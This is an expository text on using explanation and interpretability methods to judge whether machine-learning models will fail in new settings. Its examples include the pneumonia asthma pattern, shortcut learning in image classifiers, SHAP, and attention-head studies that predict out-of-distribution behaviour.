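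### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk shows what can happen when a rate does not carry over to a new setting. In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

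The project also included a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because doctors had usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides from a talk, that people with asthma also tended to seek care sooner.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they did not know what else might be wrong. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see its weight and change it.

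Caruana and colleagues later trained a new kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and described each of them with 46 features. The model has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. β₀ is a baseline. Each function f_j gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each f_ij gives the joint contribution of a pair. People can therefore look at a graph of every contribution. A contribution of −0.5, for example, would lower a patient's risk from 10% to about 6%. The model was readable and still accurate, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

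The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the rule had. The model also linked chest pain and chronic lung disease to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had not produced rules about them.

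The asthma pattern would do harm if a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit. A patient with asthma would get a low score and go home with antibiotics. She would miss the intensive care that had kept patients like her alive, so her real risk would be much higher than her score. Even if the hospital, the patients and the model stayed the same, this new use would break the connection between asthma and survival. Trott uses the term "structure-altering intervention" for an action that changes the causes people used to predict its effects.

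Ordinary tests would not reveal this danger. The test data contained the same pattern, so learning it improved the model's score, as Caruana (2022) points out in his slides. A silent test would have the same problem because doctors would still send patients with asthma to intensive care. Only a live trial could reveal the danger, and it would put patients at risk.

Recalculating the error rate for a different share of patients with asthma would not help either. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 25% die without it. The hospital's data would show a death rate close to 5% for these patients, however many there were, because nearly all of them received intensive care. An assessor who knew about the asthma pattern and its cause could tell that the model would underestimate these patients' risk at home, but not by how much. Removing asthma from the model would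 make the scores less misleading but would not solve this problem, because the model would then treat these patients as if asthma made no difference.

The project did not use the neural networks on patients, so nobody observed this harm. The prediction is based on what doctors know about asthma and how they had treated patients who had it. The prediction also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under normal care.

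### Four conditions for using an explanation

The asthma rule was easy to notice because it contradicted what doctors knew. An equally misleading pattern that looked sensible might have gone unnoticed. For an explanation to support a prediction about a new setting, four conditions need to hold:

- The explanation is faithful to the system.
- It still holds on the new inputs.
- The assessor knows how the new setting differs in the features the system relies on.
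- Whoever makes the decision reads the explanation correctly.

The researchers on the pneumonia project did not have a faithful explanation of their neural networks. They used rules from another model as a guide to what the networks had learned. They were probably right about asthma, but the rules gave them no warning about chest pain. An explanation produced from the network itself may also be wrong, as critics of heat maps point out.

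An explanation that is faithful in the original setting may fail on new inputs because the network processes them differently. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examines a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who receives something. Researchers usually find and study circuits with one narrow prompt format, so Nainani and colleagues tried variants that did not fit the circuit's supposed algorithm. They concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had thought. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one well-studied circuit in a small model.

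An assessor has to enquire locally to learn how the new setting differs, and the explanation can help them decide what to ask. In the pneumonia data, predicted risk was lower for patients whose blood urea had not been measured. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. An assessor who knew that would ask whether the new hospital tests everyone. If it does, a missing result could no longer identify the healthier patients.

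Even a correct explanation of a model can mislead someone who thinks it describes the disease rather than the data. A doctor who reads that the model links asthma to a lower risk of death might conclude that patients with asthma need less care, when they survived because they received more. To avoid that mistake, she has to know both how the model uses asthma and why patients with asthma survived.

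An explanation that does not meet all four conditions may still help guide testing. The asthma rule was not a reliable account of the neural networks, but it gave the researchers a good reason to check how the networks scored patients with asthma.

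## Finding features that will fail in a new setting

The researchers on the pneumonia project noticed the asthma pattern because one of their methods produced rules that people could read. A neural network that classifies X-rays produces no such rules, so an assessor needs another way to find out what the network relies on. She is mainly looking for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the test data but have no stable connection with it elsewhere.

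Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

### Shapley values

The search for a shortcut often begins with a feature attribution method, which scores each part of an input. SHAP, a popular one, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of feature j is

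φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include j. v(S) is the model's score when it has only the features in S, so the last bracket is the amount that adding j to S changes the score. The fraction weights these amounts so that φ_j is their average over every order in which the features could be added.

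Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for pneumonia using two features, the texture of the lung and a mark that one type of scanner leaves in the corner. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with the texture alone, 0.6 with the mark alone and 0.7 with both. The texture raises the score by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added after the mark, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The mark raises the score by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0.4 if it is added second, so its value is 0.45. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the baseline, which here is 0.6, and the scanner mark accounts for three-quarters of it.

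The formula doesn't specify what it means for a model to lack a feature, and a network needs a value for every input. According to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), SHAP programs usually replace the missing value with values from other cases and average the results. This can create combinations that never occur, such as a scanner mark on an image from a scanner that doesn't leave one. The attribution then depends partly on how the model responds to such images.

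The number of groups also doubles with every added feature, so a model with 46 features, like the readable pneumonia model, has about 70 trillion. Programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of these groups. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that two runs with different random seeds can pick out different features as important.

Researchers who study images often use other attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation works back through the network from the output to the pixels, dividing each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that fed it. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Both can produce a heat map.

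### From an attribution to a prediction

An attribution describes how a model responded to one image. To get from there to a prediction about a new hospital, an assessor can take the following steps:

1. Compute attributions for many cases.
2. Group the cases whose attributions look alike, so that a strategy the model uses on a tenth of the images does not disappear in an average.
3. Form a hypothesis about a shortcut, for example that the model treats a scanner mark as a sign of pneumonia.
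4. Test the hypothesis by altering or removing the feature and running the model again.
5. Ask whether the feature will be present in the new setting and mean the same thing there.

In the X-ray example, erasing the mark from an image with both features lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.3. This drop of 0.4 differs from the mark's Shapley value of 0.45 because the Shapley value also depends on how much the mark would add to the score of an image without the lung texture.

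The last step depends on facts about the new hospital. Suppose the mark comes from a portable scanner that the first hospital uses for patients too ill to leave their beds, and that doctors treat any score above 0.5 as pneumonia. At a hospital whose scanners leave no mark, patients with pneumonia would score 0.3 and the model would miss them. At a hospital that uses the portable scanner for everyone, healthy patients would score 0.6 and doctors would get false alarms. A hospital that uses the same scanner in the same way as the first might see no loss of accuracy. The attributions are the same in all three cases, so the assessor has to ask about the scanners.

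### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, carried out the first four steps in a different order. They compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier that uses statistical summaries called Fisher vectors. Both were very accurate on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Heat maps of horse pictures showed that the network responded to the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier responded mostly to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

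Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from car to horse.

Experts need a lot of time to study heat maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts them into groups. It found four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The program also showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make pictures square. This padding was usually plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. People had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 object categories.

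Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. They tested the classifier on altered photographs but not on a new collection, so they did not confirm the prediction. The prediction may also be too strong, because four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier had other ways of recognising a horse.

A more convincing prediction concerns a network that played a pinball video game. The network scored better than people by repeatedly nudging the virtual table, and heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. A real pinball machine tilts after a few strong nudges and ends the turn. Anyone who knows this can predict that the strategy would fail on a real machine without testing it there.

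*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to measure how well networks detect pneumonia at hospitals that did not supply their training data. External testing showed that performance varied, so an explanation of the networks could only help account for that variation.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied explanation methods to systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The explanations showed that the systems relied on confounding factors, which correlated with the diagnosis but were not signs of the disease. The systems failed in tests at new hospitals. External testing could reveal this failure without the explanations, but the explanations helped show why it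 happened.

But DeGrave and colleagues also argue that external testing cannot ensure that a system relies on signs of disease. A shortcut may work at the second hospital too. If hospitals in one country all use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that relies on recognising portable scanners will pass a test at any of them but fail at a hospital that uses the scanners differently. An explanation could warn an assessor of this before anyone uses the model there.

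### Shortcuts in unsupervised models

DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers gathered their training data, which made shortcuts easy to learn. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) simulated a dataset from early in the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available. They combined 2,597 X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, none of which showed COVID-19, with 535 from a newer collection, 342 of which did.

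PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, which their classifier took as input. PubMedCLIP had learned without labels for the task, an approach that researchers call unsupervised learning. Many developers can build on one such network, so a shortcut in it may spread to all their systems.

The classifier was 88.6% accurate, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19. It classified every NIH image correctly, but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the newer collection. Judging by the size of the test set, that was 10 of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

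Kauffmann and colleagues used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows why a network treats two images as similar. It showed that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because the images contained text. This explained the false alarms after they had occurred. Error rates for each source would also have revealed a problem, but the explanation did not require knowing where each X-ray came from.

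The explanations were more useful for predicting failures in a second experiment, with ordinary photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues used each of three general-purpose networks (CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) to classify eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. CLIP recognised garbage trucks partly from a logo in the corner of the picture, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. In the fish pictures, all three networks responded to people rather than fish. The researchers then added the logo to every truck picture and kept only the fish pictures with people in them, so neither feature could help distinguish the classes. For comparison, they tested networks trained with labels.

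| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

For trucks, the explanations correctly identified CLIP as the network that the logo would harm. They were less useful for fish, where they showed which feature might reduce accuracy, but not by how much. All three networks responded to people, but accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points for Barlow Twins and by only 2.7 for CLIP, not much more than for the network trained with labels.

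The clearest example of predicting a failure before it happened comes from the inspection of factory products. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple model that flags a product as defective if its picture differs too much from the most similar pictures of sound products. The heat maps mostly highlighted real defects, but part of the score came from the background. By separating coarse from fine detail, they found that the background contributed mainly through very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

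This made them worry that the model would be sensitive to changes in image quality. They tried shrinking the pictures with a better method that smooths out fine detail. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures had improved.

The explanation had pointed to the kind of change that would harm the model, but it could not have given the figure of 26%. Because the researchers chose the change, the experiment does not show how often such failures happen in factories. The experiment did lead to a simple repair, which was to blur the pictures before passing them to the model. With blurring, the F1 score was 0.93 under the new shrinking method.

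*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every anomaly detection model it examined relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues nevertheless present their later study as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People can easily recognise a source tag or a logo once a heat map highlights it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations also help when the assessor does not know what to look for. Its example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis, unaware that the model relies on a hospital's tag on the X-rays.

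The researchers built models with known shortcuts by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the feature to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the shortcut. They also trained normal models, which moved fewer than 10%.

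They tested four feature attribution methods, a method that measures how much an output depends on a user-specified concept, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an output. For the attribution methods, they measured how similar two heat maps looked on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical images score 1.

When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps for models that relied on it resembled a map of the tag alone, with average similarities from 0.65 to 0.81. But the methods also highlighted the tag for normal models that ignored it, with similarities from 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and the assessor still has to remove the tag and check whether the model's output changes. Neither the attribution methods nor the concept method could reliably detect the blurred background, even when the researchers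 knew about it.

On hand X-rays without the tag, the two kinds of model produced different heat maps under three of the four attribution methods. Their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues treat as weak. But the engineer has only one model and cannot make this comparison, and a heat map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

An assessor who runs an attribution method only on X-rays from her own hospital could miss a shortcut. If the original hospital's tag doesn't appear on those X-rays, the heat maps will not show that the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing images that contain the suspected feature, which here means getting images from the original hospital.

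The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants in advance about which shortcuts to look for. For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanations. Among people who saw explanations but had no warning, it was 3 for each kind of explanation. The median was 2 only among people who had both a warning and the concept method.

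Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the methods led people to reject a faulty model unless they already knew about the shortcut. Still, people without a warning became more doubtful of faulty models when they used the concept method or SmoothGrad, one of the attribution methods. They gave these models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for normal models, but were not doubtful enough to reject them.

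In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may effectively detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. But the study with 200 participants suggests that a person may not notice the difference between a faulty model and a sound one, even if an explanation contains enough information to distinguish them.

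Another option is to search the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If a network can tell positive from negative cases better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

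Developers can use this kind of search to find possible shortcuts in the data before they train a model. But it finds only the kinds of shortcut someone has thought to look for, and a model trained on the data may not learn them.

### What a single explanation can show

Günther and colleagues argue that an assessor cannot draw firm conclusions about a model from a post hoc explanation of a single output without knowing that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs.

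Suppose a model gives patients a score based only on their temperature. At 38°C the score is 0.4, and a gradient explanation shows that it is rising by 0.2 per degree. If the assessor knows that the model is a straight line, she can work out every other score, such as 0.8 at 40°C. But the model might instead be

score = 0.4 + 0.01 × sin(20(T − 38)),

where T is the temperature and the angle is in radians. This model also gives a score of 0.4 at 38°C, rising by 0.2 per degree. Yet the score never leaves the range from 0.39 to 0.41, because the curve is a tiny, rapid wave. The two models have the same output and the same explanation for this patient, but they treat a patient with a high fever very differently.

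Günther and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Take all the models that an assessor considers possible. Let F_predict be those that give the observed output, and F_explain those that give both the observed output and the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if

R(F_explain) < R(F_predict),

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels. An informative explanation leaves the assessor with a less complex set of possibilities. In the temperature example, it leaves her with one model if she knows the model is a straight line. If the model may also contain small waves, ruling out some of them does not make the remaining set any less flexible.

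The proofs cover several popular methods. Gradient explanations are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of unlimited depth. SHAP uses the model's behaviour on much of the data, not just near one patient, but the Shapley values for a patient depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with that patient. A tree of unlimited depth can give those cases outputs that fit the explanation and still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is informative if the assessor knows that the tree has a limited depth.

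An assessor can also ask the developer to guarantee that an explanation stays nearly the same for nearby inputs. In the temperature example, the slope of the wave changes from 0.2 to −0.2 by about 38.16°C, so the assessor can rule out the wave if the guarantee holds within half a degree. Günther and colleagues prove that such a guarantee makes gradient explanations informative for models whose slopes have a known limit.

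These results give a mathematical reason to doubt that an explanation will hold for another hospital's patients. But they cover everything a model might do in principle, and a trained model may be much smoother. Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers whose outputs change only gradually. Their theory shows whether an explanation contains any information but does not yet measure how much.

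They also note that many uninformative explanations remain uninformative when combined. If each explanation carries some information, they expect that many together should make it possible to tell whether a model uses a shortcut, but they leave this for future work.

The argument weakens conclusions drawn from heat maps alone more than it weakens the five-step procedure. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed the heat map of a horse picture only to suggest what to cut out. They then tested that suggestion by removing the tag and observing the effect.

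### Checking an explanation

When assessors cannot check an explanation against the truth, they can check whether several methods agree on it. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) require different methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of an output. They also require each method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones.

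Applying the test takes some care because methods measure slightly different things. In the X-ray example, the Shapley values are 0.15 for the lung texture and 0.45 for the scanner mark. A method that removes each feature from the full image gives 0.1 and 0.4. Both methods rank the mark first, so an assessor would probably count this as agreement. Schuster and Boge let the context determine how much difference is acceptable.

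Popular methods often fail these requirements. According to Schuster and Boge, some studies found that SHAP rarely agreed with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case. Researchers have also found that a trained network's heat maps can look very similar to those produced before it had any training. Martens and colleagues warn that when methods disagree, a provider can choose the explanation that hides an awkward feature, so an assessor should not rely only on explanations that the provider has selected.

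Schuster and Boge accept that agreement between explanation methods does not prove an explanation is right. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, all four attribution methods highlighted tags that the normal models ignored, so an assessor who relied on their agreement might have rejected a sound model. Schuster and Boge offer no new experiments and say that researchers still have to find out how closely the consistency of explanations is related to their accuracy.

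Altering the suspected feature gives stronger evidence because it shows how the model's output changes. An assessor can erase a scanner mark from a new hospital's X-rays and count how many scores change, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses.

But an edited image may be unlike any real one, and the model may react to the edit rather than to the missing feature. Testing the same edits on another model helps to rule this out. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with their two classifiers, and the neural network's output hardly changed, so the edits had not made the horses hard to recognise.

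The explanation made it possible to choose a useful test, although supporters of the Validation View could say, with some truth, that altering the tags is just another test and that the explanation contributes little. An image has far too many features to alter one by one, and nobody had thought of altering the tags on the horse pictures before the heat maps.

Inherently interpretable models avoid unfaithful explanations. Caruana and colleagues, for example, could see the asthma pattern directly in a graph. This benefit is harder to get with images, because a list of weights for thousands of pixels would mean little to most people.

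A simple formula can also hide a shortcut. The model that inspected factory products only measured the distance between pictures, so anyone reading its formula could have seen that irrelevant fine detail counted as much as a real defect. Kauffmann and colleagues still used attributions to find out how much the fine detail contributed.

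## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

Cutting the tag out of a horse picture tests one change that someone had already thought of. A new setting may differ from the old one in ways nobody has listed, and an assessor may have no data from it to experiment with. Some researchers therefore study a network's internals on familiar inputs only, use what they find to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and then check the prediction.

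In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose predicting a model's behaviour on unseen inputs from its internals as a new goal for interpretability research. They compare this to the tolerances engineers specify for an instrument, which list the cases where it may fail. Researchers have more often tested an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. But when a hospital adopts a model, the inputs usually change while the network stays the same.

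### Two rules that fit the same data

Testing such predictions requires networks that behave alike on familiar inputs and differently on new ones. Li and colleagues produced them using strings of brackets. Each network had to label a string true or false, and two rules gave the right label for every string in the training data:

- Counting rule: a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
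- Nesting rule: a string is true if it also never has more closing brackets than opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule requires o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule requires this and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `((()`. The rules give different answers for a string such as `())(`, which is true under the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but false under the nesting rule because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The researchers kept all strings of this kind out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as unfamiliar inputs.

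They trained 270 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had one to three layers and about 53,000 to 153,000 weights. The models also differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data and a few other training settings, including weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training unless they are useful.

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time, and many of the rest fell in between. Varying only the starting weights or the order of the data could change how often a network followed the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points. Even a very large test on familiar strings would not have revealed these differences.

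### A heuristic that appeared only on new inputs

Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They labelled a string true if its first symbol was an opening bracket and false otherwise. On familiar strings, this heuristic would correctly label every true string but only half of the false ones, so it would be about 75% accurate. These networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so they must have been doing something else there.

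All 18 were one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that a network later learns to suppress it on familiar strings, but the suppression fails on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this. One-layer networks that ended up counting often went through a stage in which their results on unfamiliar strings matched the heuristic. And every one-layer network trained with weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs, ended up counting. But the researchers did not find the part of the network responsible.

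An assessor with a faithful account of how these networks handled familiar strings could still have missed the heuristic. The researchers discovered it by running the networks on unfamiliar strings.

### Attention heads that predicted the rule

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. When the network processes a symbol, each head gives every symbol so far a weight that determines how much information the head takes from that symbol. Li and colleagues looked at these weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its label.

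They call a position a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets up to that point. In `())(`, the only violation is at the third symbol. Let a(j) be the weight that a head gives to position j. The head tracks violations in a string if, for some threshold t > 0, one of these conditions holds at every position:

- a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j), so the head favours violations.
- a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j), so the head favours the other positions.

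For example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 on the four symbols of `())(` would meet the first condition with a threshold of 0.3. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

Checking nesting may require a network to track where the violations are, which counting brackets does not. It was therefore reasonable to expect networks with hierarchical heads on familiar strings to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer for most unfamiliar strings. Of the networks that did so, 68% had such a head. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

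The 96% figure is less impressive because only 2% of two-layer networks leaned strongly towards counting, so anyone who knew this could have done well by guessing that every two-layer network followed the nesting rule. Li and colleagues therefore also compared predictions based on the heads with predictions based only on training settings, such as the number of layers. They used the AUC to measure how well each method ranked networks that followed the nesting rule above those that did not.

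The researchers first split the networks at random, fitting each method on 150 of them and testing it on the other 120. The training settings had an AUC of 0.95 and the heads 0.85. The researchers then tested networks with a combination of layers and weight decay that was missing from the fitting data. The AUC of the training settings fell to 0.54, barely better than chance, while the heads had an AUC of 0.73. A few simple statistics about the attention weights did slightly better than the heads in both tests (0.88 and 0.75). Looking inside a network was therefore most useful when there was no record of how similar networks had behaved.

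### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Each model had about 19 million weights. For instance, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, because they are the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", they are different words. Moving the main clause's auxiliary verb gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary verb gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

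Every model was perfect on familiar sentences, where both rules work. The researchers found 59 models with attention heads that put more than a fifth of their weight on the main clause's auxiliary verb in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that favoured that rule, 85% had such heads.

These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, favoured the main-clause rule. Finding such a head in a model raised the probability that the model favoured this rule from 67% to 76%, and finding none lowered it to about 40%. This evidence is useful but would not be enough to establish which rule any one model favoured.

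### Heads that work against the rule they predict

An attention head can be a sign that a network follows a rule without helping the network follow it. To test whether the heads in the bracket networks helped, Li and colleagues made every head give equal weight to all the symbols, which removed the attention patterns and left the rest of the network unchanged. If the patterns helped the networks follow the nesting rule, the networks should then have followed it less often.

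Some hierarchical heads always favoured violations. Removing the patterns from networks with these heads made the networks follow the nesting rule less often on unfamiliar strings, as expected. Others, called sign-matching heads, favoured violations only if the string ended in one. Removing the patterns from networks with sign-matching heads made the networks follow the rule more often, although these heads were just as strongly associated with it. In the question task, removing the patterns had little effect.

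Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads either arise as a by-product of learning the nesting rule or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. An anaesthetist can use that link without believing that hair colour changes how a drug works. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues had already used the bracket task in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024) to argue that observation can predict behaviour on new inputs without causal experiments.

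But the surprising result applies to heads classified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which an assessor would not have seen. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing the patterns tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less often for both types. The choice of strings matters because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The heads an assessor could have found in advance may therefore have helped with the rule more often than the main result suggests.

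Removing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even in networks where it had a large effect on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If an assessor disables part of a model and sees no change on familiar inputs, that part may still matter on unfamiliar ones.

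### Locating a causal variable

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examines the parts of a model that cause its answers and uses them to predict which of that one model's answers will be wrong. Li and colleagues instead asked which rule each of many networks had learned. Most of the experiments by Huang, Tao and colleagues use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights.

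One of their tasks resembles the indirect-object task that Nainani and colleagues studied in GPT-2. Suppose the model receives "Ann and Bob were working at the shop. Bob decided to give a book to" and has to output the unrepeated name, Ann. Earlier research suggests that such a model first computes whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then outputs the name in that position. The intermediate result, "first" or "second", is a causal variable.

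To find where the model stores this variable, the researchers use pairs of prompts:

1. They take a second prompt with a different value, such as one where Carla and Dan are working and Carla gives the book. The answer is Dan, so the value is "second".
2. They run the model on both prompts and record its activations, the numbers it computes, at a chosen layer and word.
3. They replace part of the activations for the first prompt with the corresponding part from the second.
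4. They let the model finish and look at its answer to the first prompt.

If the replaced part contains the variable, the answer should change from Ann to Bob, the second name in the first prompt. An answer of Dan would suggest that the part contains the name itself. If the answer is still Ann, the researchers would have to look for the variable in another part.

The part they replace is a set of directions in the activations, because a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons. If the rows of a matrix Q are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the new activations are

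r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_first + QᵀQ r_second.

I is the identity matrix. The first term keeps everything in the first prompt's activations except what lies along the chosen directions, and the second term adds the second prompt's activations along those directions. Distributed alignment search adjusts Q over thousands of prompt pairs so that the answers match the hypothesis as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the answer matches.

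### Two ways to predict mistakes

In counterfactual simulation, researchers use a variable located inside the model to judge its answer to an unfamiliar prompt. For example, the prompt might contain Chinese names, and the model might answer with the first one.

1. The researchers collect familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. They run the model on the new prompt and record its activations along the located directions. If the model worked in the usual way, these should contain the value "first".
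3. They insert the activations into each familiar prompt in turn.
4. They count how often the model then gives the first name in the familiar prompt.

With k familiar prompts, the score is

score = (1/k) × (number of prompts where the answer matches the hypothesis).

If 19 of 20 answers match, the score is 0.95 and the original answer is probably right. If only 11 match, the score is 0.55, which suggests the model did not reach its answer in the usual way and may well be wrong. The method would miss a mistake if the model clearly computed the wrong position and then used it as usual.

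Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. The researchers train a simple classifier on the located activations from the familiar prompts to predict whether the variable is "first" or "second". They then apply it to the new prompt and use the probability of the more likely value as the score. A score of 0.98 means the activations clearly match one value, while 0.55 means they lie between the two, so the model is more likely to make a mistake.

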